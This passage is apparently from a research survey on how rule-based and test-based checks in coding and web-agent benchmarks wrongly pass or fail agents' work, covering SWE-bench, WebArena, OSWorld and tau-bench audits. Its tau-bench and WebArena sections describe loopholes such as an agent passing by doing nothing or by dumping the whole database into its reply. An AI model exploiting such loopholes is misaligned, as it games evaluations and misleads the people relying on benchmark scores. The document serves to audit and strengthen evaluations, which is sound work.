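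*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* comes closest to showing which error is more common, since it supports its findings on both errors by running code. But its two rates can't be compared directly, because the 55% for false negatives counts tasks and the 26.1% for false positives counts patches. The paper also treats a patch as wrong only if there is evidence that it broke something that had worked, so the false positive rate leaves out incomplete fixes that broke nothing.

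Running code can't prove a patch correct, so the audit would still need people to read the patches that failed the checks but seem correct, and maintainers to explain what they wanted where the issue is unclear.

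## How rule-based checks misjudge web and computer tasks

Experts who review agents' attempts at web and computer tasks find that hand-written rules fail correct work more often than they pass incorrect work. The share of passes that are wrong varies a good deal between benchmarks. In one large review, about one pass in six was wrong, while an audit of desktop tasks found no wrong passes.

### What each kind of rule gets wrong

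Rules differ in what they examine, and each kind can pass a failed attempt or reject a successful one. In the last row, *backend state* means data stored behind the pages, such as a database record or a file.

| What the rule checks | Wrong work it would pass | Correct work it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | The agent names the right customer but cancels someone's order by accident on the way | "The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park", when the recorded answer is "Acadia National Park" |
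| Part of the answer | "100", when the right answer is "10" | "Miller, Sean", when the recorded answer is "Sean Miller" |
| The page's address | The agent never sorts a list by price, on a site whose address is the same either way | The agent opens the right page after the site has changed the format of its addresses |
| Text on the page | The agent sets the right price for one product and also changes the price of another | The right text is on the page, but a redesign has renamed the element that the rule reads |
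| Backend state | An airline's agent ignores a customer who wants a refund that the rules forbid | The agent names a photo of Mount Hua "Mount Huashan.jpg", which is not on the list of accepted names |

The cancelled order, "Miller, Sean", the unsorted list and the second price are hypothetical. The other examples come from real benchmarks.

Exact matching mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, since wrong answers seldom match the recorded one letter for letter and a few extra words are enough to fail a correct one. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the national-park answer as an example from WebArena. Partial matching allows extra words, but it also passes wrong answers that happen to contain the right string. *TimeWarp* (2026), a later web benchmark, matches only whole words, so "10" no longer matches inside "100".

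WebArena uses the lenient rule, `must_include`, more often than `exact_match`. *Surfer 2* (2025), which introduces a computer-use agent, counts 176 tasks that use the first and 45 that use the second. Its developers replaced both rules with a majority vote among five language-model judges, so their scores are hard to compare with those from the original rules. *WebChoreArena* (2025) applies WebArena's matching functions to a new set of tedious tasks and probably inherits their weaknesses. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, whose makers audited the tasks and reference answers.

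Rules about addresses and page text also depend on the site staying the same. WebArena avoids this problem by running its own copies of websites, but OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, sends agents to some live ones. For example, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that Apple changed the parameters in the addresses of its product-comparison page. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. Many of the checks looked for page elements by their class names or positions, which web developers change freely. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks. Since 13 out of 46 is also 28%, the figure appears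 to assume that UI-TARS would have completed every broken task.

Zhu and colleagues also mark down WebArena and OSWorld because their checks don't detect damage outside the part of the state that the task should change. They credit a third benchmark, tau-bench, with comparing the entire database, although it had one of the most striking false positives.

### Passing by doing nothing

In tau-bench, an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop and must follow the company's policies. The check compares the final database with the expected one. For some tasks, the agent's replies must also contain certain text.

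In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. The correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, and the task requires no particular text in the reply, so an agent that never looks anything up and never answers also passes.

Zhu and colleagues built an agent that stops immediately. It passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o. They also built an agent that replies with the whole database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because it also satisfied the few checks that search the reply for a piece of text, which can be as trivial as "4". Repeating the tasks doesn't expose either agent, since each passes the same ones every time.

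These results measure how many tasks an agent can pass without doing the work, although the paper describes them as overestimating performance by 38% and 40%. An agent that reads the policy and correctly refuses the refund passes the same tasks. A real agent's score could therefore be inflated by anywhere from 0 to 38 points, and finding out how much would require reading its conversations. The check does catch some errors in these tasks. An agent that scores only 35% must have failed some tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing, probably by making changes it should have refused.

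WebArena has similar loopholes. Its checks ignore irrelevant text around the recorded answer, and the language model that compares answers accepts an empty reply to an impossible task. The model can also get ordinary comparisons wrong. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The recorded answer is 63 minutes, but the model accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults inflate WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

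A checklist for benchmark designers is based on cases like these. WebArena satisfies 5 of the 10 items about whether its checks recognise success, tau-bench 4 of 8 and OSWorld 2 of 3. These scores give little indication of how often a check errs or in which direction. WebArena even gets credit for tolerating redundant words, although redundant words made the national-park answer fail.

### Comparing the rules with expert judgments

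Lù and colleagues measured both errors by having people judge the attempts independently of the rules. They collected 1,302 trajectories, which are full records of what an agent saw, reasoned and did on one attempt. The attempts cover 351 tasks from five benchmarks:

- WebArena (100 tasks)
- VisualWebArena (100 tasks that depend on images)
- WorkArena (18 basic tasks in ServiceNow's business software)
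- WorkArena++ (100 more complex tasks in the same software)
- AssistantBench (33 questions that require searching the live web)

Four models made the attempts: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Llama 3.3 cannot process images, so it did not attempt VisualWebArena.

Six experts who research web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning in each trajectory. They recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed on a label. A second annotator also labelled GPT-4o's attempts at WebArena and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues did not measure agreement on the other benchmarks, so those labels could be more or less reliable than the ones for WebArena.

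They set aside 196 trajectories for development and used the other 1,106 to test both the rules and 12 language-model judges. The judge with the highest overall precision was GPT-4o, given a text version of the final page:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |

The rules failed 44% of the correct attempts, and 16% of their passes were wrong. The judge failed far fewer correct attempts, but about 30% of its passes were wrong.

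For three of the benchmarks, the published percentages are detailed enough to work out the counts behind them:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Correct, according to the experts | Passed by the rules | Wrong passes | Correct work that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 81 | 17 | 55 |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 54 | 8 | 33 |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 24 | 4 | 32 |

On WebArena, the four agents score an average of 26% under the rules and 38% under the experts' judgments. Correcting only the 17 wrong passes would lower the rule-based score to 21%, even further from the experts' figure. Tightening the rules without also making them recognise more correct answers would therefore make the average score less accurate, although each remaining pass would be more reliable.

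The GPT-4o judge passed 151 of the same 310 attempts. It wrongly passed 45 and missed 13 correct ones, for 58 errors in total, compared with 72 for the rules. Its average score of 49% is about 11 points above the experts' 38%, while the rules' 26% is about 12 points below. The rules are still the better choice for collecting successful attempts while keeping out bad ones, even though they reject nearly half of the good ones.

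The rules also change how the agents rank. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL scores higher than GPT-4o under the rules (29.5% against 25.6%), but GPT-4o scores higher when experts judge the results (42.3% against 33.3%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the experts rated highest, has the largest drop, from 55.1% under expert judgment to 30.8% under the rules. Llama 3.3, which they rated lowest, drops only four points. An agent that completes more tasks has more correct work for the rules to reject, although the way each model phrases its answers probably matters too.

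### Why precision varies so much between benchmarks

The overall precision of 83.8% hides wide differences. The descriptions of the checks below follow Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, except for WorkArena++, which belongs to the same family as WorkArena:

| Benchmark | What the rules examine | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 100% |
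| VisualWebArena | Answers, addresses and page state, with some checks on images | 85.2% |
| WorkArena++ | ServiceNow tasks with several parts | 83.3% |
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page state | 79.0% |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the live web | 25.0% |

The pattern is partly due to what the rules check. An agent is unlikely to fill in every required field of a business record correctly by accident. WebArena relies heavily on checking for short strings, which can appear in a wrong answer much more easily.

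The difficulty of the tasks also affects precision. By the counts above, the rules passed 8.9% of the wrong attempts on WebArena, 4.1% on VisualWebArena and 1.4% on WorkArena++. WorkArena++ has by far the strictest rules, but its precision is slightly below VisualWebArena's because only 15% of its attempts were correct, compared with 29%.

AssistantBench's low precision of 25.0% rests on very few cases. The overall precision implies that the rules passed at most 12 of its attempts, and perhaps only 4. At most nine of at least 100 attempts were therefore wrongly passed, so these rules may be no more lenient than WebArena's. The agents rarely answered correctly, so a few accidental matches outnumbered the real successes. WorkArena's perfect score also calls for some caution because it comes from 18 basic tasks and a few dozen passes.

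Counting side effects as failures could lower all of these figures. The experts recorded side effects separately from success, so an agent that bought the requested product along with several others could count as successful. Some of the passes that Lù and colleagues counted as correct may therefore be false positives.

### An audit of desktop tasks that found no false positives

OSWorld's tasks include editing documents, changing settings and moving information between applications. When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the files and programs. XLANG Lab, which created the benchmark, spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024. Outside organisations still reported about 300 problems, and a team of about ten people then spent about two months on a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified.

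In many of the problem cases, the scripts rejected valid work. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The empty line between the paragraphs can reasonably have either spacing, but the script accepted only one. Another task is to join two data files, but the instructions don't specify what to do with the second file's header row. In a third, a user wants a custom background in VS Code, a code editor. The designers had marked this task as impossible because the built-in options don't allow it, but an extension does. The check would have failed an agent that installed the extension and passed one that gave up.

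XLANG Lab fixed many tasks by making the scripts less strict. For example, some now accept approximate page addresses or ignore a missing dollar sign in a column of prices. These looser checks could accept incorrect work.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks and reviewed every attempt that the benchmark's scripts passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 202 tasks and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, passed about 81. The reviewers found no false positives. Assuming they caught every error, the true share of wrong passes is very unlikely to exceed 1.3%.

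Two annotators then reviewed the failed attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one found 37 false negatives and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Cui and colleagues kept the script's verdict when the annotators disagreed. The 34 agreed cases make up about a fifth of the model's failures, and counting them as passes would raise its score from 55.9% to about 65%.

In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the agent had to identify Mount Hua in a photo and rename the file after it. The script accepts "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not "Mount Huashan.jpg". In another task, the agent switched Chrome's language to Korean with typed commands instead of through the menus, and the script did not detect the change. A third example is more debatable. The agent had to add a column to a table that occupies columns A and B, and it put the new column in D, but the script checks only column C.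 Cui and colleagues blame an ambiguous instruction, but many users would consider a table with an empty column in the middle wrong.

The absence of false positives is striking but not conclusive. The reviewers knew that the scripts had passed these attempts, which may have made them less suspicious. Cui and colleagues also point out that screenshots often don't show whether a task succeeded, because the evidence may be in a file or setting that never appears on the screen. They had a stake in the result too, because they were testing their own automatic judge, and its precision for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from 79.2% to 94.0% when human labels replace the scripts' verdicts.

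Even so, the finding fits the results for WorkArena, where the rules also check stored records and produced no wrong passes. Checks on backend state seem reliable when the task requires a specific change that an agent is unlikely to make by accident. They are weak when the correct outcome is no change, as when an agent should refuse a refund in tau-bench. Some WorkArena++ tasks are also deliberately impossible, which may explain some of its four wrong passes.

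### Studies that examine only failures

Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of these, 93 came from trajectories that Lù and colleagues had published, and 57 came from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified. Two language models read every trajectory, including the screenshots, and classified it as a genuine failure, correct work that the check rejected, a broken task, or unclear. Two groups of people independently labelled 104 of the attempts, including all 74 where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

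| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **All** | **150** | **16** | **7** | **5** |

In total, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a margin of error from 10.4% to 22.0%. In one WebArena task, the agent had to find which of the ten most popular posts in a book forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the check marked its answer wrong. An OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data. In the broken AssistantBench tasks, search engines had stopped working or required proof that the user was human.

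These shares agree well with the experts' labels. In the counts from Lù and colleagues, 24% of the attempts marked as failures on WebArena and 15% of those on VisualWebArena were correct, while Dong and colleagues found 22% and 13%. Both sets of attempts come from the same collection, so the agreement supports the labels but doesn't show that the rates hold for newer agents. On OSWorld-Verified the share was 14%, lower than the roughly one-fifth that Cui and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The samples are small, and the agents differed.

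The labels varied with the reviewer and with whether screenshots were available. Among the 104 attempts that all four reviewers labelled, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% from one reviewer to another. One language model found 14 cases where correct work was rejected when it had screenshots and 8 without them, and the other found 10 with them and 6 without.

Like OpenAI's February audit, this study started from failures, and Dong and colleagues say it cannot count false positives. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of all 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena, also measures false negatives. Lù and colleagues, however, examined both passes and failures and still found strictness to be the larger problem.

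### When the experts may be wrong

All of these error rates assume that the human labels are right. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 30 randomly chosen trajectories that had ended within the step limit and that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successful. One expert annotator reviewed the agents' actions, reasoning and screenshots and judged 8 of the 30 to be failures.

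In one disputed case, the agent was asked to open the item whose image was a desktop screenshot. It instead opened a spring mattress advertisement whose image was a phone screenshot. An annotator in a hurry could easily miss the difference.

Rosset and colleagues report a false positive rate of about 0.27, but this figure is the share of labelled successes that they dispute. With only 30 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. Some of the disagreement may come from a different standard. Under their guidelines, they allow small errors such as rounding a price, but an attempt fails if the agent did something unrequested with real consequences or made a claim that the screenshots don't support. Lù and colleagues' experts recorded side effects separately.

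Even with these doubts, the recheck could change how the two errors compare. Suppose that 8 in 30 of WebArena's 119 labelled successes, or about 32, were actually failures. If these were spread evenly over the attempts that the rules passed and failed, the rules would have wrongly passed 34 attempts instead of 17 and wrongly failed 40 instead of 55. Precision would fall from 79% to 58%. If the rules had already failed all 32, precision would stay at 79%, but only 23 correct attempts would have failed. In both cases, the rules would still reject correct work more often than they passed wrong work, but the margin would be much narrower, at 40 to 34 or 23 to 17 instead of 55 to 17.

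However, rechecking the successes can only lower their number, and the experts may also have labelled some good attempts as failures. When two of the experts labelled GPT-4o's WebArena attempts, they disagreed on about one in ten. The 17 wrong passes are a smaller share, one in eighteen of the WebArena attempts, so in some of them the rule may have been right and the expert wrong.

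## Whether stronger checks can catch wrong work without rejecting correct work

Stricter checks are an obvious way to stop incorrect work from passing. Researchers have added tests to programming benchmarks since at least 2023, and scores have usually fallen as a result. But lower scores don't prove that the new tests are better, because tests that reject correct work also lower scores.

EvalPlus, an early demonstration from 2023 by Liu, Xia, Wang and Zhang, strengthened the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short problems in which a model writes a single function from a description. According to Wu and colleagues, the method starts with inputs written by a language model and alters them, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. It discards any input that breaks the problem's conditions, runs the reference solution on the rest, and records its outputs as the expected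 results. HumanEval ended up with about 80 times as many tests. Li, Xu and colleagues report in *Probe to Generate* (2026) that pass rates on the two collections fell by 15% to 20%.

Short functions suit this method because their output depends only on the input, and usually only one output is right. In a repository, someone first has to find the code whose behaviour matters, and a test may need other packages and stored data to run. The reference patch may also add behaviour that nobody asked for, and a test that expects this behaviour will reject correct patches that leave it out.

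### Finding where to test

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, extended the idea to SWE-bench. (Yu also led the later SWE-ABS study.) UTBoost works in six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository's folders. It picks the three files where new tests most likely belong.
2. It sees those files reduced to the headings of their classes and functions, and picks the relevant ones.
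3. It reads the full code of these and picks the lines where tests should go.
4. It reads those lines with ten more on either side, and writes tests along with any imports they need. It does this 61 times per task, mostly at settings that make its output more varied.
5. The new tests run on the reference patch and on each agent's patch that passed the original tests. If the two behave differently, the agent's patch is suspect.
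6. Two of the researchers, who have four years' experience in software testing, read the tests and patches and agree on whether the original tests were inadequate.

One task comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the issue asked for it to handle missing data. The original test removes values from both columns. A patch from an IBM agent drops the missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length. This works when both columns have the same number of missing values, but fails when only x has one, which is the case UTBoost's added test checks. The patch is clearly wrong because the issue asked for missing data to work.

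### Reading the test log correctly

SWE-bench determines which tests passed using a parser, a short program that searches each line of a printed log for a test's name and result. Django's logs can put the name on one line and a description with the result on the next, and the parser then records the description as the name. One task's list of pass-to-pass tests therefore contains an entry called "Regression for #9362". The parser stores results by name, so two tests with the same description would share one entry, and a pass could overwrite a failure.

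Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that looks back through the log until it finds a real test name. This changed the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with insufficient tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Wrong patches that the added tests caught | 170 | 92 |
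| Wrong patches that the new parser caught | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches that either caught | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The two subsets share some tasks, so 36 distinct tasks have insufficient tests. The wrong patches total 345. Nearly half of the wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified had passed because the parser misread the log. Fixing the parser is the safer of the two repairs, since it only enforces tests that the projects' developers wrote and that the reference patch passes.

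The added tests rejected 28.4% of the passing patches on the 23 tasks in Lite and 15.7% on the 26 in Verified. These tasks all had known gaps, so the rate across either benchmark is much lower. At the top of the Verified leaderboard, Amazon's agent lost seven passes and fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, while devlo's lost three and fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving the two tied.

UTBoost's tests soon became less effective. When the SWE-ABS researchers ran them on 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents submitted in 2025, the tests rejected only 105, on 10 tasks. UTBoost finds gaps in a benchmark's tests by comparing the reference patch with an agent's passing patch, so it can only strengthen the tests for tasks that some agent has already passed. Li and colleagues object that its assessment of a benchmark therefore depends on which agents it has. Newer agents may not repeat the mistakes earlier agents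 made.

### Writing faulty patches to find the gaps

SWE-ABS, which Yu and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, doesn't wait for agents to make mistakes. It writes faulty patches of its own and checks whether the tests notice:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes further tests that include unusual cases.
2. It reviews its own tests for details that only the reference patch would satisfy, such as an exact error message or an order that the issue does not require, and loosens them.
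3. A program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
4. GPT-5 writes up to two altered versions of the reference patch, called *mutants*, that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests.
5. Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference.
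6. If a faulty mutant passes the strengthened tests, GPT-5 writes a test that the reference passes and the mutant fails. If a mutant that behaves like the reference fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

One mutant concerns astropy, an astronomy library that reads QDP files, in which the word "NO" should mark a missing value regardless of capitalization. The reference patch accepts any capitalization, but the mutant accepts only "NO" and "no". The existing tests use only those two spellings, so the mutant passes even though it would fail on a file containing "No".

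On SWE-bench Verified, the first batch of tests caught at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks and lowered the average score by 10.3 percentage points. Testing the lines that had not yet run raised these totals to 198 tasks and 11.3 points, and using the mutants raised them to 251 tasks and 14.6 points. More coverage helped only a little, probably because a test can run a line without checking its result.

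The vote in step 5 seems reliable, since it agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 mutants. The loosening in step 6 offers weaker protection than it appears to, because mutants start from the reference patch and even a harmless one may closely resemble it. In the paper's example of a mutant that behaves like the reference, the only difference is a missing comment. Such a mutant can't reveal a test that would reject a correct patch with a different design.

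### A password that is a number

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches, but some of these patches are more clearly wrong than others. Yu and colleagues use a Django task as their main example. The issue asked for Django to pass the password through the environment variable `PGPASSWORD` when it starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. An environment variable can hold only text, so the reference patch first converts the password with `str(passwd)`.

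Another 25 patches pass the password along without converting it to text. The original test still passes because its password, "secret", is already text. The added test uses the number 123456, which the reference patch converts to the text "123456". The 25 patches leave it as a number and fail.

Someone who wrote a numeric password in Django's settings without quotation marks would run into this fault. However, Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue asks only for a reorganisation of the code and doesn't mention numbers. Maintainers might disagree about whether the code should do the conversion or users should enter the password as text. Either way, one decision about this test determines 25 verdicts. The 2,184 rejections come from 251 tasks, an average of nearly nine each, so a few unfair tests could account for many of them.

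Other rejections are hard to dispute. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that creates a copy of a record. According to the issue, the button should depend on permission to add records, not permission to change them. One agent's patch required both permissions, so a user who could only view and add records still did not see the button. The original tests did not include such a user.

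### Tests tied to the reference patch

Yu and colleagues inspected the added tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 had tests tied to the reference patch. GPT-5 had already reviewed its tests for this fault, so the automatic safeguards had missed all 53.

In one of them, pytest crashed when it tried to display a piece of binary data. The reference patch displays the data safely and cuts the text off at 42 characters, although the issue doesn't specify that limit and the function the patch uses allows 240 characters by default. One added test requires at most 42 characters, and another requires the text "0x", which comes from the way the reference prints certain objects. A patch that fixed the crash but printed a longer line would fail.

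The researchers revised or removed the faulty tests before computing their main results. They also report that, without the 53 tasks, the strengthened tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the passes. The 53 tasks therefore account for 501 rejections even after the corrections, nearly a quarter of the total. If all 501 were mistaken, the main figure would fall from one in five to less than one in six, which is still a large share.

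Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 tasks as a false negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. Two of them independently sorted the patches by cause and discussed any disagreements:

| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
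| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong type of data | 7 |
| Unhandled extreme or empty input | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

This classification shows what kinds of mistakes the tests catch, and the password patches are listed under wrong data types. It can't show how often the tests reject correct patches, because it has no category for them. The recheck by Shen and colleagues allowed for correct patches and found several.

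### Two numbers for every new test

Evaluating a stronger check requires measuring both the share of wrong patches it rejects and the share of correct patches it accepts. Wu and colleagues explain that if the patches stay the same and every test must pass, adding tests can only reduce the number of passes or leave it unchanged. The score is therefore almost certain to fall, whether the new tests are good or bad.

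Suppose 100 patches pass the original tests, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. Two teams each add tests:

| | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches kept | Patches that still pass | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Cautious additions | 12 of 20 | 79 of 80 | 87 | 91% |
| Harsh additions | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 66 | 97% |

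Patches that pass the harsh tests are the most likely to be correct, so these tests may suit someone choosing patches to keep. But they make 18 mistakes, only two fewer than the original 20, and the resulting score is 14 points too low. The cautious tests make 9 mistakes, and the resulting score is 7 points too high. The cautious tests are better for comparing agents, although they catch fewer wrong patches.

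No one has measured both the share of wrong patches that SWE-ABS catches and the share of correct patches it keeps across the whole benchmark, but a recheck by Shen and colleagues allows a rough estimate. In their samples, 8 of 60 rejected patches were correct and 3 of 30 accepted patches were wrong. If those shares held for all 11,041 patches, the strengthened tests would catch about two thirds of the wrong patches and keep about 96% of the correct ones.

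The estimate comes from Django alone, and 3 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 4, so the true share of wrong patches caught could be between 45% and 90%. The share of correct patches kept falls to about 85% if patches that fail only on behaviour the issue may not require count as correct.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured both numbers directly for tests that coding agents write. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and sorted them by whether they passed the official tests. They then ran each agent's tests on all the patches for the task:

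| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most wrong patches of the twelve configurations tested, but its tests rejected half of the correct ones. Its tests were fully correct in only 9.2% of tasks, meaning that they failed on the unrepaired program and gave the right verdict on every patch. No other configuration exceeded that rate.

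One test suite written by GPT-5.6 Sol made both kinds of error. It tested a fix for the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did not, so they accepted a patch that the official tests reject. They also required an error when the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue specifies neither the order of the addresses nor an error for an empty setting.

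These figures can't be used to judge SWE-ABS, which had the reference patch to work from and people to inspect the tests. The wrong patches in this study had failed the official tests, so they are probably easier to catch than wrong patches that passed them. The official tests also supply the labels, so a correct patch that they reject counts as wrong. Still, the results show that a model can appear excellent at catching mistakes partly because it rejects too many correct patches.

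### A more cautious way to add tests

Li and colleagues built PROBE, a program that screens its tests more strictly than SWE-ABS does. Like SWE-ABS, it alters the reference patch and looks for versions that still pass the original tests. Some alterations are mechanical, such as swapping "and" for "or", and a language model writes others. In 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one altered version passed. PROBE keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes it and at least one altered version fails it. The test must also remain valid when the code is rewritten without changing its behavior, and a language model checks that it doesn't depend too heavily on the reference patch.

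PROBE produced 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks. They lowered the scores of the ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%, whereas the ten highest-scoring agents in Yu and colleagues' study lost between 10.8 and 17.2 percentage points. PROBE's smaller drop may mean that it rejects fewer correct patches, misses more wrong ones, or both, so its figure is not necessarily more accurate.

PROBE's main example is more clear-cut than the numeric password example. Django's `escape()` function replaces certain characters with codes so that a browser displays them safely, and `urlize()` reverses those codes before it turns web addresses into links. For an issue that changed the format of the codes, the reference patch updates both functions, but a patch from the agent Trae updates only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still handles only the old format. The developers' test passes because it checks `escape()` alone.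 PROBE's test runs one function after the other and catches the mistake.

### What stronger tests do to leaderboards

Under SWE-ABS, all 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard changed position. The leader, Trae with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Sonar's agent rose from eighth to second because it lost only 10.8 points.

The reshuffle looks dramatic partly because the agents' original scores were so close. Only 8.4 points separated first place from thirtieth, while individual agents lost between 10.6 and 18.4 points. Scores on 500 tasks also have a sampling error of about two points, so some of the original order was probably due to chance.

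Yu and colleagues also rescored 29 models that had all run in the same simple agent, with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. The order barely changed across this wider range, with Claude Opus 4.5 still first and no model moving more than three places. Weak tests therefore seem to distort comparisons between models with similar scores much more than comparisons between strong and weak models.

The three best models in this group lost 21% to 23% of their passes, and the three weakest lost 27% to 30%. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a larger share of an agent's passes are wrong when it solves fewer tasks. But the evidence is slight, because the weakest models had only 40 to 51 passes each and some stronger models lost just as large a share.

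A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and rejected at least one previously passing patch in 97 of them. The average score on these tasks fell by 16.5 points. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the fall across the whole benchmark would be smaller. They report inspecting the added tests by hand only for SWE-bench Verified, so more of the rejections on SWE-Bench Pro could be mistaken.

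### Rebuilding SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, took a different approach in October 2026. It repaired the tasks themselves, over several rounds that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes:

1. The team repaired 40 task environments, some of which had leaked files belonging to the tests.
2. An automatic audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks. Engineers revised them, mainly to align the instructions with the tests, and repeated the audit until about 700 passed.
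3. Two further audits flagged 200 tasks. In one, a language model and a person compared the instructions with the tests and the reference patch. In the other, a language model read the failed attempts of four agent setups. After review, 68 of these tasks carried a repair, 43 stayed as they were, and 89 left the benchmark.
4. A final review edited 340 more tasks, mostly the files that control which tests run and how the results are read.

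The new version has 642 tasks. In total the team repaired or removed 480 of the original 731, but most of this work concerned false negatives:

| Defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Faulty scoring program or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
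| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Mixed |

More than four fifths of the affected tasks had a defect that makes correct work fail. In one, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required the folder's name without the ".app" ending, but the instructions did not say to remove it. No agent setup had solved this task. After an engineer added the missing rule, all five systems shown in the paper's comparison solved it.

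In another case, the agent's patch and the hidden tests both edited the same sample file. The old scoring program could not apply the tests' edit on top of the agent's, so a correct patch failed. Such conflicts caused 44 failed runs. The new program restores the file before applying the tests' edit.

To verify a revised instruction, the team had a second engineer write a solution from the text alone, without seeing the original task or the reference patch. The team accepted the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good way to check that the tests don't reject correct work, because the engineer wrote the solution independently of the reference patch. But it adds only one correct patch per task, and a correct solution with a different design might still fail.

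The team tested less carefully for incorrect solutions that pass. It confirmed that an empty patch fails every task and blocked several ways of cheating, but these steps don't show whether the tests would reject an incomplete fix that involves no cheating. Where tests checked too little, the engineers generally removed the task instead of writing new tests. One removed task, from the program flipt, required functions to store and retrieve data in a cache. Its tests covered only error cases, so a retrieval function that never found anything would pass.

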